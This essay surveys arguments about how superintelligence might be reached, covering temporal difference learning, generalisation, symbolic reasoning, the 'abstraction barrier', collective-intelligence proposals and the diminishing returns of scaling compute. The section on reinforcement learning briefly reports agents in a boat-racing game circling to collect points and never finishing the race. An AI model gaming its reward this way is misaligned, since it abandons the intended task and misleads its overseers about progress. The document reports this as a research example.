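Sutton's complaint that language models rely on human knowledge comes with a positive proposal, which is to let a system learn from the consequences of its own actions. With Andrew Barto he developed a method for this in the 1980s called temporal difference learning. The agent keeps an estimate, V(s), of the total reward it can expect from its present situation s. It acts, receives a reward r, and finds itself in a new situation s′. The error in its estimate is then:

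δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

The factor γ, slightly below one, makes distant rewards count for less. The agent raises its estimate for s if δ is positive, meaning that things have turned out better than expected, and lowers it if δ is negative. A chess program that loses its queen can learn that the previous position was worse than it had estimated, without waiting to lose the game. Temporal difference learning thus assigns credit more precisely than learning from the single final score that Sutskever described to Patel. Neuroscientists later found that the brain's dopamine system appears to work similarly.

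David Silver, Sutton's former student, led research on reinforcement learning at DeepMind until 2026. In 2017 his team's AlphaZero was given the rules of chess but no human games. It learned by playing against itself and beat Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs. Silver now wants to develop general intelligence the same way. His company, Ineffable Intelligence, raised over $1 billion in April 2026, and Transformer reports that it has no product and probably won't for quite some time. Under his plan, the system wouldn't learn by imitating human data, so its abilities would have to come from reinforcement learning. Today reinforcement learning mostly refines abilities that a system gained in pretraining.

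But most work lacks the clear results of a game and a perfect simulator like AlphaZero's, in which millions of attempts cost almost nothing. Agents can also learn the wrong behavior from a bad reward. In an early OpenAI experiment with a boat-racing game, agents drove in circles to collect points and never finished the race. Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind scientist, told Transformer that models trained on human writing inherit something close to human values, and that by building those first we may have "dodged a bullet".

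Learning from experience can also be slow. Waymo's self-driving system has covered more than 200 million miles on real roads and billions more in simulation, whereas a learner in Florida must log 50 supervised hours before getting a licence. Silver's approach would make a system independent of human text, but the system would still need a way to learn more from each hour of experience.

### Learning from less

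Sutskever told Patel that the central problem is that models generalise dramatically worse than people. He compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours, memorises every technique and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Sutskever expects the second student to have the better career, and thinks current models are a more extreme version of the first. Developers collect every programming problem they can find, generate more, and train models on all of them. The models become superb at these problems but don't acquire the judgement one would expect to come with that skill.

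An easy reply is that evolution had hundreds of millions of years to prepare the brain for seeing, moving and dealing with others, so pretraining should be compared with evolution rather than with childhood. Marblestone similarly suggests that people may be better only at learning what matters in the human world, not at learning everything. Sutskever accepts much of this for vision and movement. But he points out that language, mathematics and programming are too recent for evolution to have prepared us for them specifically, and that people still learn them from much less data than models do. He infers that people have a better general way of learning.

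He told Patel that he had opinions about what that way might be, but wouldn't share them. His company, Safe Superintelligence, has released no system that others could examine. In public he has instead offered a history of the field, in which researchers experimented freely from 2012 to 2020, then spent five years scaling up what they had found, and must now return to research, "just with big computers". He thinks scaling suited companies because it was a low-risk way to spend money. They knew roughly what they would get from a larger model, which nobody knows about a research project.

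His observation matters more for some tasks than for others. If developers can generate as much practice as they like, as in mathematics or software, a superintelligence needn't learn from as few examples as a person does. Where each piece of data requires a clinical trial or a change in the law, there won't be millions of examples, and a system that needs them will stay weak however much compute it has. Dario Amodei's guess that the inefficiency "probably doesn't matter" is therefore more convincing for programming than for medicine.

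### Adapting to novelty and reasoning with symbols

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet argued that skill at a task is weak evidence of a system's intelligence, because a developer can produce that skill with enough training data. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows and how much practice it has had. To test for it, he made a collection of coloured-grid puzzles called ARC. Each puzzle shows a few examples of a grid before and after a transformation, and the solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, which should make memorisation useless.

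Chollet proposes program synthesis as a remedy. For each new problem, the system searches for a short program that reproduces all the examples, and a neural network suggests which programs are worth trying. If the program works, it applies exactly to new cases. The Go programs similarly used learned estimates of which moves were promising to guide an explicit search.

The psychologist Gary Marcus has argued for decades that neural networks need symbols, meaning explicit rules with variables that can stand for anything. In one of his early examples, a network learns to copy binary numbers but trains only on even ones, which all end in 0, and then fails to copy odd ones. A person quickly grasps the rule "output whatever comes in", which holds for any input. Large models train on much broader data, so gaps like this are harder to find. Marcus claims that they remain, and that combining networks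 with symbolic reasoning, an approach known as neurosymbolic AI, would remove them.

Yuan Cao, who left DeepMind to found Unreasonable Labs, describes a language model as "a very, very dense net" that always has some small holes. He wants to connect the model to a graph of concepts that can keep changing after training, and has raised $13.5 million to build a system that proposes scientific hypotheses. His company reports that when an engineer asked its system for a printable sheet that was strong, flexible and light, the system suggested a layered lattice modelled on a butterfly's wing. Transformer's journalists then gave the problem to Claude Opus 4.8, an ordinary language model, and got a similar answer that looked passable to them. Scientists had been publishing papers on such lattices for decades. The example shows how hard it is to prove that any system has produced a new idea, because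 its makers would have to rule out that the idea was in the training data.

Developers have already given language models access to symbolic tools. An agent can write a program, run it and read the output, or submit a proof to software that checks every step. Marcus can reasonably claim this as support for his position, since the rules are explicit and outside the network. But it also weakens the case for starting again, because developers added the symbolic part to a large pretrained model.

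### The abstraction barrier

Alexander Lerchner, a DeepMind researcher who worked with Genewein and colleagues, thinks the gap lies in forming concepts. His "abstraction barrier" hypothesis is that systems trained mainly on the products of human thought can't get beyond the concepts those products contain. People had to extract concepts such as force from the world and then test them against it over centuries. A language model receives them ready-made in words. It can store more of them than any person and recombine them faster, but on this view it can't make a fundamentally new one.

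Genewein and colleagues illustrate the barrier with a thought experiment in which a modern model is trained on as much text as today's models, but the text contains only scientific knowledge from before Newton. They think it highly improbable that the model could reason its way to general relativity, let alone quantum mechanics, without calculus, universal gravitation or electromagnetism to build on.

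That seems right, but it would be equally true of a person. Nobody in 1650, however gifted, could have arrived at relativity by reading. The theory required better telescopes, precise measurements of light and more than two centuries of mathematics. The thought experiment therefore doesn't distinguish a system that can't form concepts from one that lacks the observations that would make them necessary. A fairer version would give the model instruments and time, and compare its results with those of the scientists who had them.

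Some researchers have begun to train models on old text. Hugging Face's *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* describes a model first trained on 22 billion tokens written before 1900. Its developer then used reinforcement learning to train it to reason about observations that contradict the physics of the period, such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. The model scored 0.58 on the developer's own test, and a later version did better. But whoever selected those observations already knew where the old physics fails, and choosing the right anomaly is a good part of the discovery.

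These models are also still weak. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) reports that the basic GPT-1900 model, with 3.3 billion parameters, answered 24 per cent of a set of hard school science questions correctly, about what guessing among four options would give. Modern accounts of old events can also leak into the training text. *Introducing talkie*, which describes a model trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, reports that a larger model at the level of GPT-3 is in development. A clear success by any of these models, free of leaks, would be strong evidence against the barrier, but a failure would be only weak evidence for it.

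*Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) tests whether current models can set aside concepts they already have. The researchers had three leading models reason within Aristotle's physics, which contradicts nearly all the physics in their training data. The models passed only 6 of 15 trials. GPT passed four of its five, Claude two and Gemini none. The structure of the answers was always sound, and every failure came from a return to Newtonian ideas. Five trials per model is a small sample, and physics students might make the same mistake. Still, the result fits the suspicion that these models struggle to set aside familiar concepts, though the spread between the three suggests that some struggle more than others.

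Lerchner's underlying philosophical argument is that computation manipulates symbols, and that symbols mean something only because an experiencing agent has decided which physical states stand for what. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026), which defends this argument, stresses that its main target is the claim that machines can be conscious. Applying the argument to discovery takes a further step, because a system without experience might still find a new quantity that improves its predictions, and that may be all science needs.

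*LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (2026) agrees with Lerchner that models inherit concepts that people have already tied to the world, and that they can reproduce the results of a discovery without the reasoning that led there. But it argues that not every discovery requires a body, since Max Planck's step towards quantum theory involved no bodily experience or physical interaction. If so, cameras and robot arms may not be what models are missing.

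Genewein and colleagues themselves call the barrier a potential bottleneck and an open question. They also say that systems such as FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, which use language models to search for programs, have found solutions that go beyond their training data. Lerchner could fairly answer that a new algorithm is built from existing concepts, but this makes the hypothesis difficult to test until someone specifies what would count as a new concept. Genewein and colleagues think that even if the barrier is real, it might limit only single systems, and that large groups of them could still become superintelligent.

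### How much is missing

A few critics go further, arguing that neural networks can't reach general intelligence at any scale. In *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks*, Bui (2025) calls them a "sophisticated sponge" without the structure that intelligence requires, and draws partly on two philosophical arguments. The first is John Searle's Chinese Room, in which a person who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book. Searle concludes that following rules isn't understanding. But he stipulates that the answers are as good as a native speaker's, so his argument doesn't limit what such a system can do, which is all that the definitions of superintelligence used here concern. The second argument starts from Gödel's theorem that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic contains truths it can't prove. This argument counts against machines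 only if human reasoning is free of the same limit, which nobody has shown, and it would apply to every computer program, including LeCun's and Marcus's. Bui's own objection is that networks are static. That describes models with frozen weights, and researchers working on continual learning are trying to change it without giving up neural networks.

The most cited evidence of doubt among researchers is a survey that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published in March 2025. Of 475 respondents, 76 per cent thought it unlikely or very unlikely that "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield AGI. The wording leaves open what counts as a current approach, so a respondent who expected success from today's models plus continual learning could have answered either way. The result matches the consensus that Genewein and colleagues report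 about the present recipe if respondents read the phrase narrowly, but it would be a much stronger claim if they read it more broadly. The question was about AGI, but anyone who doubts that scaling will produce AGI presumably doubts that it will produce superintelligence.

The sample leaned heavily towards universities, and people who choose to answer a survey may differ from those who don't. University researchers have less access to the largest models than people in industry and a smaller financial stake in them, which could bias their judgement in either direction. The survey's date matters more, because respondents answered when models that reason at length were only months old, and before nearly all the achievements now cited in favour of scaling. No later survey of similar size appears to have repeated the question, so the 76 per cent is best read as a record of opinion in early 2025.

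Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, takes a middle position. In an interview quoted by Transformer, he said that existing techniques might scale up to AGI "with some innovation", and gave a roughly even chance that "one or two big ideas" are still missing. Both his company and OpenAI act as though they are unsure that the present design will be enough. Google DeepMind is investing in world models as well as larger language models, and OpenAI has hired Noam Shazeer, a co-author of the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, to study new architectures.

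Genewein and colleagues state that scaling up basic pretraining is "not sufficient for ASI or AGI", but add that nobody relies on it any more. Developers have already added reinforcement learning, long reasoning and software tools to the pretrained transformer without replacing it. If they add continual learning and better planning in the same way, the critics will have been right that something was missing, but the field will not have had to start again as they claimed.

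This reply works less well against problems that come from training on a fixed collection of data. Genewein and colleagues list several. The least familiar is a kind of self-deception. Suppose a model learns from records of doctors' decisions. In these records, patients who received antibiotics usually had bacterial infections, because the doctors had seen signs that they didn't write down. When the model later prescribes antibiotics itself, it may treat its own decision as evidence that the infection is bacterial. More records of the same kind won't correct the mistake, because they don't include the results of the model's own choices. The model has to act and observe those results, as Sutton recommends. Genewein and colleagues note that problems of this sort have become less severe with each generation of models, and they leave open whether further additions will remove them or some will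 require a different way of learning.

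## The case that problems too large for human committees need a different kind of AI

Another argument for a different kind of AI starts from the limits of human groups. Climate change, poverty and the oversight of AI involve so many people and interactions that no committee can take them all in. People who make this argument doubt that one very large model could either, so they want a system that combines many minds, whether human, artificial or both.

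The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Some problems involve more people, facts and interactions than any group can discuss.
2. Adding members to a group adds disagreement and communication faster than it adds insight.
3. One larger model does not remove this limit.
4. Solving such problems therefore takes a system built to combine many minds.

Arithmetic supports premise 2. A committee of six contains 15 pairs of people, and a committee of 60 contains 1,770. In an hour's meeting, each of the six can speak for ten minutes, but each of the 60 can speak for only one. The larger committee has 118 times as many pairs who might misunderstand each other, but it knows at most ten times as much, and probably less, since many members will know the same things.

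But this arithmetic applies only if everybody talks to everybody, which in a company of 10,000 people would mean about 50 million separate conversations. Large organisations avoid that. *Towards a Science of Collective AI* (2026) notes that large groups make coordination easier by using layers or networks, which range from strict hierarchies to loose, market-like arrangements. Premise 2 is therefore fairly safe for an ordinary committee, but much less safe for a government, a market or a science.

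### Three ways for a committee to fail

A problem can be too large for a committee in several senses, and climate policy is too large in all of them. One is that the committee may have too much to know. If a government can adopt or reject each of twenty measures, it has more than a million possible packages to choose from, and the effects of each depend on how industries, households and other governments respond. Nobody knows all of this, so the committee would fail even if its members agreed on everything and communicated perfectly.

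A committee may also have too much to communicate. A farmer knows which wells have started to run dry, and a grid engineer knows which power line will overload first, but this knowledge doesn't reach the people who decide, or it reaches them in a report they have no time to read.

Finally, the members' interests or values may conflict. Suppose there are 100 similar countries, and that cutting emissions costs a country 10 units but brings every country, including itself, a benefit of 1. If all of them cut, each gains 100 and pays 10, which leaves it 90 better off. But a country that holds back while the other 99 cut gains 99 and pays nothing. Each country does better by holding back, whatever the others do, and if they all hold back, none of them gains anything. *The Computational Foundations of Collective Intelligence* (2025) lists this outcome, mutual defection, among the ways in which groups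 fail, along with groupthink and spiralling costs. More facts or a better discussion wouldn't change these incentives, but a treaty that fined defectors more than 9 units would. Even then, governments could disagree about values, such as how much the welfare of people in 2150 should count against that of poor people today.

The UNDP, the United Nations' development agency, describes many projects that pool ordinary people's knowledge to adapt to a changing climate. Volunteers map heat stress with sensors, for example, or monitor mosquitoes. The agency found less evidence that organisations in the Global South use such methods to reduce emissions. This may be because pooling knowledge helps most where the contributors benefit, as they do from a flood warning. But many of these countries also emit relatively little, so they may have other priorities.

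### Williams and the orders of intelligence

Andy E. Williams, a researcher who has worked at the Nobeah Foundation in Nairobi, makes the most ambitious version of the argument. In *General Problem-Solving Ability in Natural Systems as a Model for Computation*, he compares people with single cells. Five hundred million separate cells, the number he assumes for a bird, have never organised themselves to fly, and they couldn't recognise the right way to do it even if someone showed them. He thinks human groups are in a similar position with "wicked problems" such as poverty, and need a new form of organisation to solve them.

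The comparison shows that a group can gain a kind of ability that its members lack. But it leaves out the conflict of interests that makes climate policy so difficult. The cells of a bird have almost identical genes, so a cell has little to gain by working against the rest, while countries that negotiate over emissions have a great deal to gain by working against each other.

Williams calls the organisation he has in mind decentralized collective intelligence. In *Why Linear AI Safety Hits a Wall*, an essay from January 2025, he sorts intelligence into "orders". A single neural network that optimises numbers has first-order intelligence, several networks that share meaning have second-order intelligence, and groups of such groups have third-order intelligence, with no fixed limit on the number of orders. He expects problem-solving capacity to grow exponentially with each order. The essay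 is mostly about AI safety. He argues that hiring more auditors can't keep pace with the interactions among AI systems, and also mentions climate action as an application of decentralized collective intelligence.

The steps depend on a shared semantic representation, which is roughly a common map of concepts and the reasoning that connects them. If a village worked out a fair way to ration water in a drought, software could use the map to recognise the general pattern and suggest it to an electricity company that has to ration power. People could then reuse each other's solutions without meeting, which would help when there is too much to know and too much to communicate. Williams calls the process by which participants refine the map "semantic backpropagation", after the algorithm that traces a neural network's errors back to its weights.

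Williams also considers giving the whole task to one central computer. In *Defining and Quantifying an Exponential Increase in General Problem-Solving Ability Within Groups*, a paper from about 2021, he argues that part of the solution to a wicked problem might lie with every person on earth. A central process might collect all this information, he says, but would lose the diversity of opinion needed to explore it. He adds that nobody could keep such a process from serving the interests of whoever runs it. The second objection is a good reason to distrust a central system, but it doesn't show that the system would be incapable, and premise 3 is about capability.

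Another of Williams's arguments is out of date. He describes AI as extending human problem-solving by a "narrow rod" that a programmer has to redesign for each new topic. This was a fair description of specialised programs, but a current model can go from contract law to chemistry without being redesigned.

### How fast would capacity grow?

The paper from about 2021 contains a calculation that makes the claim of exponential growth easier to check. Williams defines intelligence as the volume of "conceptual space" that a mind can explore in a given time, and credits an average person with 100 units, after the average IQ score. The capacity that a group needs to explore all its members' ideas is then:

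V = 100 × N × (1 − X) × (1 − Y)

N is the number of people, X is the share of a person's ideas that overlap with other people's, and Y is the share of other people those ideas overlap with. If there are 7.5 billion people and both shares are a quarter, V is about 421 billion.

The paper's title describes an exponential increase, but the formula makes capacity only proportional to the number of people, N, so each person adds about 56 units however large the group is. Even this seems generous, because each new member should contribute less as the group grows and other members already have more of his or her ideas. IQ scores also can't be added together, because they rank people against each other and don't measure an amount of anything.

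Williams (2025) describes the orders more formally in *Intelligence Sequencing and the Path-Dependence of Intelligence Evolution*. An ordinary network connects concepts in pairs. At the second order, a connection can join any set of concepts, and at each higher order it joins sets of the connections below. This does produce exponential growth. Ten concepts form 45 pairs but 1,023 sets, and each additional concept roughly doubles the number of sets.

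But the exponential growth is in the number of combinations that a group could consider. Having a billion policy packages to choose from doesn't help a committee that can't examine a million. The group would need a way to find the few useful combinations, which the definition of the orders doesn't provide.

Readers of the January 2025 essay made a similar complaint when it appeared on the forum LessWrong. One asked for the mathematics and then had Claude list what was missing. The list included a mechanism for semantic backpropagation, a growth rate, and a definition precise enough to tell whether a given system counts as a decentralized collective intelligence. Williams offered to send his algorithm and some case studies privately. He also replied that a community which accepts only mathematical or testable arguments may exclude the ideas it needs. The essay describes a related problem in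 which funders want results before they will pay for a large trial, but only a large trial could produce those results.

The funding trap affects many unusual ideas, but it doesn't answer the readers, because writing down an algorithm and a predicted growth rate requires no funding. Williams has since reported a simulation in which participants who developed business ideas together produced exponentially more of them than participants who worked separately. He doesn't present this as final empirical validation, and the results of such a simulation depend heavily on how much its designer assumes cooperation helps.

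A further reply makes the theory hard to test. Williams, in *Assessing the Potential Impact of General Collective Intelligence*, argues that a revolutionary idea has to convince experts in many fields, and that beyond some number of experts no individual can explain it to them all. He concludes that groups fail to recognise such ideas, and he thinks his own is an example. The general point has some truth, since interdisciplinary work often struggles to find reviewers. But experts would also reject a mistaken theory, so their rejection isn't evidence that his is right.

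### Connecting people

Louis Rosenberg, who founded the company Unanimous AI in 2014, focuses on communication. He wrote in VentureBeat in November 2023 that conversations work best with four to seven people. In larger groups, everyone gets less time to speak, and the debate turns into a series of monologues. He proposes dividing 1,000 people into 200 groups of five, each with its own chat room. An AI agent listens to each group and presents its main points in a neighbouring group, as if it were another member. He took the idea from schools of fish, in which each fish reacts only to those nearby but information still crosses the whole school.

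Rosenberg calls the goal "collective superintelligence". His design reduces the amount of communication, since the 200 small groups contain 2,000 pairs of people, whereas a single room of 1,000 contains 499,500. But people hear ideas from other groups only second-hand. If the groups formed a circle and each heard only from the one before it, an idea would go through 199 summaries before it reached the last group. A better layout would shorten the route, but an unusual idea might still be lost after a language model had retold it several times.

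For climate policy, such a system could bring the farmer's knowledge of dry wells to people who would never have met the farmer. Its effect on conflict is less clear. Unanimous AI's *Unleashing Collective Superintelligence* presents the approach as a way to keep human values at the core of every decision. Keeping people in the system keeps their values in it, including the values that divide them. An early test that Rosenberg describes did not involve such divisions, because people were estimating the number of gumballs in a jar and had no reason to oppose the correct answer.

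His approach has also moved closer to ordinary AI agents. He now writes about people and AI agents deliberating together, and *Evaluating the Participation of Proactive Scouting Agents in Real-time Human Team Meetings* (2026) used his company's platform to study agents that take part in meetings. As such agents contribute more of their own ideas, the result depends less on the people in the meeting.

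Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research, thinks superintelligence has existed for thousands of years. In a November 2025 talk, reported in Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence*, he named corporations, democracies and religions as examples, because they can do things no individual can. *Why Glen Weyl Says Superintelligence Is Already Here—and It's Social* (2025), from Columbia's Data Science Institute, adds markets to the list. On this view, AI should extend the relationships among people, and separating it from those relationships makes it dangerous and less useful.

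This is partly a disagreement about words. Weyl compares a society with one person, while Genewein and colleagues' definition uses large groups of experts as the comparison. The Effective Altruism Forum entry *Collective superintelligence* also has a stricter definition than Weyl's, requiring that a system of many smaller intellects vastly outperform any current cognitive system across many general domains. If existing societies are cognitive systems, they can hardly qualify, since they would have to outperform themselves.

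Weyl's more useful idea is common knowledge, which means that everyone knows something, knows that the others know it, and so on. In "The Emperor's New Clothes", everybody can see that the emperor is naked, but they act on it only after a child laughs in public. A similar lack of common knowledge can hold up climate policy. Fifty governments might each be willing to tax carbon if the rest did too, but wait because they don't know the others are willing. A public commitment by all of them would then be enough to get them to act. Weyl points to Polis, a tool used in Taiwan that shows people the clusters of opinion among them and what those clusters have in common.

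Common knowledge doesn't help in the 100-country example, where each country gains by not cutting even if it is certain the others will. Weyl's approach works on conflicts that come from misunderstanding or mistrust. It can make a conflict of interests clearer, but somebody still has to change the incentives.

### Societies of AI agents

In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Google researchers Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) expect the next leap in intelligence to be social, as they think earlier ones were. Language let each generation build on what the last one knew, and writing and bureaucracy let institutions carry out plans that outlasted their members. A Sumerian scribe who kept the grain accounts did not know what the system did for the economy. The researchers expect billions of people to work with even more AI agents. An agent with a hard problem could copy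 itself, give each copy part of the work and combine the results, and the copies could do the same.

They conclude that developers should put as much effort into institutions for agents as into the agents themselves. A court works because the duties of judge and attorney are well defined, no matter who fills the roles. Agents could have similarly defined roles, and some could check others on behalf of different parties. In climate policy, one government's system might estimate national emissions, and a rival government's might audit the estimate. Such checks would help with conflicts of interest, because a country is more likely to keep a promise if it can verify that others are keeping theirs. But governments would first have to agree on the rules and on a penalty for breaking them.

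One piece of their evidence weakens premise 3. Evans and his colleagues report that reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 produce a kind of debate in their chain of thought, with questions and corrections from different points of view. The evidence that this debate contributes to accuracy on hard problems comes partly from prompting the models to do more of it. Nobody had trained them to debate, but the behaviour increased when reinforcement learning rewarded them only for correct answers. If more ordinary training makes one model behave more like a group, then a scaled-up model and a society of minds are not so different.

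Singer and Garzino Demo (2026), in *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, would object that this internal debate isn't diverse enough. When a model criticises its own answer, the criticism comes from the same training data as the mistake. If the data contain nothing about some chemical reaction, neither the answer nor the criticism will draw on knowledge of it. The two philosophers want teams of AI agents that differ from one another. They expect such teams to search more widely, pursue unpopular hypotheses for longer, and let some members take risks while others check the evidence.

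Singer and Garzino Demo's example of an unpopular hypothesis is that bacteria cause stomach ulcers. For decades most researchers blamed excess acid, and after one influential study in the 1950s they almost stopped looking for bacteria. A few dissenters kept looking and turned out to be right. A more uniform profession might have given up the idea altogether. Dissent also takes up people's time and strains goodwill, and Singer and Garzino Demo think these burdens could be far smaller for AI agents.

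They describe three ways to make agents differ. A developer can add randomness to one model's answers, give copies of it different perspectives (such as an economist's and a political theorist's), or use models with different training data or architectures. Only the last avoids their own objection to self-criticism, because a model has the same gaps whether it plays an economist or a political theorist. Several companies already sell access to their models, so a developer could assemble a mixed team today without inventing anything.

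Singer and Garzino Demo also rely on a 2004 theorem by Lu Hong and Scott Page, according to which diverse groups can be expected to outperform groups of experts at sufficiently difficult problems. The theorem assumes that all members rank solutions the same way. This is reasonable in a search for better battery materials, but not in a negotiation between a coal exporter and a low-lying island, whose governments may agree on every forecast and still prefer opposite policies.

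The table matches each version with the kind of failure it mainly addresses.

| Version | Main failure addressed | Possible use in climate policy | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williams | Too much to know and communicate | Reusing solutions across fields and countries | How the shared map would work |
| Rosenberg | Too much to communicate | A discussion of one plan among thousands of people | Groups that want different things |
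| Weyl | Too much to communicate, and conflicts due to mistrust | Showing governments or voters where they agree | Countries that gain by holding back |
| Evans and colleagues | Conflicts of interest | Audits of each other's emissions | Who sets and enforces the rules |
| Singer and Garzino Demo | Too much to know | A wider search for technologies and policies | Which goals to pursue |

### Does the conclusion follow?

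Williams assumes that no human group could solve poverty or climate change without his kind of platform, because none has reliably done so. But the failure of human groups so far doesn't show that they can't succeed. In 1987 governments agreed to cut the production of chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, although that problem was also global and also gave countries a reason to leave the effort to others. It was easier in other respects, because few companies made the chemicals and substitutes were being developed. This suggests that incentives and available technology matter at least as much as the number of people involved.

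An AI system might also fail at problems that human groups can't solve. Some obstacles, such as the time it takes to replace power stations, would be the same for any mind or group of minds. Combining minds doesn't guarantee better results either. *Superminds Test* (2026) defines collective intelligence as a group doing better than its best member would alone, and says that adding more agents or better ones doesn't ensure this. The agents also have to exchange information in a useful way. Williams, in *Turning the Cacophony of the Internet's Tower of Babel*, agrees that more opinions, or more diverse ones, needn't converge on a more intelligent one. His shared map is supposed to make them do so, which makes its missing details important.

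The network scientist Petter Holme raises a related objection to Evans and his co-authors in the blog post *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future*. Human groups produce collective stupidity as well as collective intelligence. Holme suggests that the two might now be in balance, in which case neither people nor AI agents modelled on them would get much further. His example is the diminishing returns of academic science. He doesn't claim to know this, and science may be slowing because the easier discoveries are gone rather than because scientists have become worse at working together. But Evans and his co-authors can't settle the matter by appealing to history either, since many groups have made their members more foolish. Holme thinks people should stop arguing from analogies with human society, because agents may soon develop in ways that have no human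 parallel.

Premise 3 is the weakest part of the argument. If a committee has too much to know, a larger model may be what it needs, because it can read far more and compare far more policies than any group of people. If the committee has too much to communicate, a model could read every submission and answer each contributor separately, so the members wouldn't need to talk to each other. Rosenberg's design uses language models for a similar purpose. People would still have to tell the system what they know and want, but the argument doesn't show that a scaled-up model couldn't run the committee, or replace it for questions of fact.

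A single model is limited in how much it can consider at once. Genewein and colleagues suggest that specialised agents could get round this limit by dividing the work. This supports using many agents, but they could all be ordinary large models, so a developer could accept all five proposals and keep scaling transformers. The argument from large problems therefore gives little support to the search for a new architecture or learning method.

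Premise 3 is most convincing for conflicts of interest and values, where one larger model would help least. But a system of many minds has much the same difficulty. The definition in *Superminds Test* requires a common scale for measuring the results of individuals and groups, and a dispute about values is partly a dispute about which scale to use. When asked at a workshop described in *Frontiers in Collective Intelligence* (2021) what rapid progress in other fields implies about collective decisions in politics, the political scientist Henry Farrell answered that political problems are different in important ways.

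Williams largely avoids this difficulty by assuming, in the paper with the formula, that the best collective outcome is also the best for each individual. Elsewhere he describes his system as aligned with collective interests by definition. The assumption is false for climate policy, at least without compensation, because the owner of a coal mine loses from a policy that saves an island. An AI system might design a payment that makes both of them better off, perhaps better than any diplomat could. Governments would still have to raise the money and trust each other to pay it.

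## Does more computing power keep buying more ability?

Most of the proposals for combining many minds could run on ordinary large models, so they depend, like the case for scaling, on developers continuing to get more ability from more compute. Whether that continues depends on how much ability each increase in compute adds, and on how long the supply of chips, data, power and money can keep up.

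### Twenty doublings to halve the error

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, thinks extra compute improves models much less than the usual graphs suggest. In *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), an essay from the research organisation Forethought, he re-examines the graph of loss against compute that Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020. Both axes are logarithmic, so the line falls steadily even though each equal step along the horizontal axis multiplies the compute by ten. Halving the loss from 6 to 3 takes a million times as much compute.

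The million follows from the exponent. The loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05. If accuracy is the inverse of the loss, then the compute needed for a given accuracy a is:

C = k × a^20

The compute required grows as the 20th power of accuracy, so doubling the accuracy takes about a million times as much compute. The data required grows as the 11th power and the number of parameters as the 13th. Computer scientists seldom call a problem tractable if the resources it needs grow faster than about the third power.

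A power law makes steady progress increasingly expensive. Going from a billion dollars of compute to ten billion lowers the loss by 11 per cent, the same as going from a million to ten million. Each such step adds nine times the cost of the previous training run.

Ord's figure looks far worse than the earlier worked example, in which a hundredfold increase halved the error. This is mainly because the formula from Hoffmann and colleagues first subtracts the error that no model could avoid, which leaves much less to halve. The remaining error is arguably the fairer measure of what a model still has to learn, but the compute needed to reduce it still multiplies at every step. Ord thinks better algorithms don't change this pattern. If each step took ten times as much compute as the previous one before an algorithm improved, it still does afterwards.

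Ord doesn't conclude that scaling was a mistake. GPT-3 used about 70 times as much compute as GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 70 times as much as GPT-3, and each was clearly better than its predecessor. Companies could afford these increases because they started from small sums, and a system able to replace much of human labour would be worth spending enormous sums on. Ord also thinks the poor returns suggest that some other learning method scales better, since people don't need an internet's worth of text to become intelligent. His analysis is therefore a reason to look for new methods too.

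### Why pass rates can rise quickly

Most users care whether the program runs or the proof is correct, rather than about the loss. This kind of success can change much faster than the underlying error. For example, if a task has 100 steps, a mistake at any step ruins the result, and mistakes at different steps are independent, then a small drop in the error rate per step can greatly raise the chance of success.

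| Chance of a mistake at each step | Chance of completing the task |
|---|---|
| 4% | 2% |
| 2% | 13% |
| 1% | 37% |
| 0.5% | 61% |
| 0.25% | 78% |

The error halves from each row to the next. Two halvings turn a model that almost never finishes into one that finishes more than a third of the time, which users may experience as a sudden new ability. But the improvement doesn't take any less compute. If each halving took a hundred times more compute, those two would take ten thousand times more. Mistakes also matter less in real tasks than in this calculation, because an agent can notice a mistake and go back.

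The research organisation Epoch AI uses a similar curve to compare models across tests of different difficulty. In Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), the chance that a model answers a question correctly is:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(θ − d)))

Here θ is the model's ability, d is the difficulty of the question, and s sets how sharply the chance of success rises as ability passes difficulty. With s equal to 1, a model two units below the difficulty succeeds 12 per cent of the time, a model equal to it 50 per cent, and a model two units above it 88 per cent. As ability rises steadily, scores on any single test therefore rise slowly, then rapidly, then level off, so a plateau may only mean that the test has become too easy.

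### Reinforcement learning has a ceiling

Reinforcement learning now uses a large share of training compute, and its returns scale differently from those of pretraining. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord estimates them from two graphs that OpenAI published in 2024 with o1, its first reasoning model. The graphs plot the score on AIME, a difficult mathematics exam for school students. Using 100 times more test-time compute raised the score from about 20 to 80 per cent, while 100 times more reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33 to 66 per cent. The reinforcement learning line is half as steep on a logarithmic axis, so raising the score from 20 to 80 per cent would take 10,000 times more training. This is consistent with a later OpenAI graph, in which a 10,000-fold increase raised the score from about 26 to 88 per cent.

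Ord then makes a rougher estimate. Each new generation from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100 times more pretraining compute. Older studies suggest that a similar gain takes about 1,000 times more test-time compute, and reinforcement learning needs twice as many factors of ten, or about a million times more compute. xAI trained Grok 4 on 200,000 chips. Scaling up that training run a million times would take a million new data centres of the same size and five years of the world's electricity. The estimate combines several uncertain ratios, so the true figure could be far from a million, but even a thousandfold increase would be hard to pay for.

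The early gains from reinforcement learning were cheap because developers had used so little of it. When it costs 1 per cent as much as pretraining, using ten times more raises the total cost by only about 9 per cent. Once the two cost the same, as an xAI chart suggested they already did for Grok 4 in July 2025, the next tenfold increase in reinforcement learning multiplies the total cost by 5.5.

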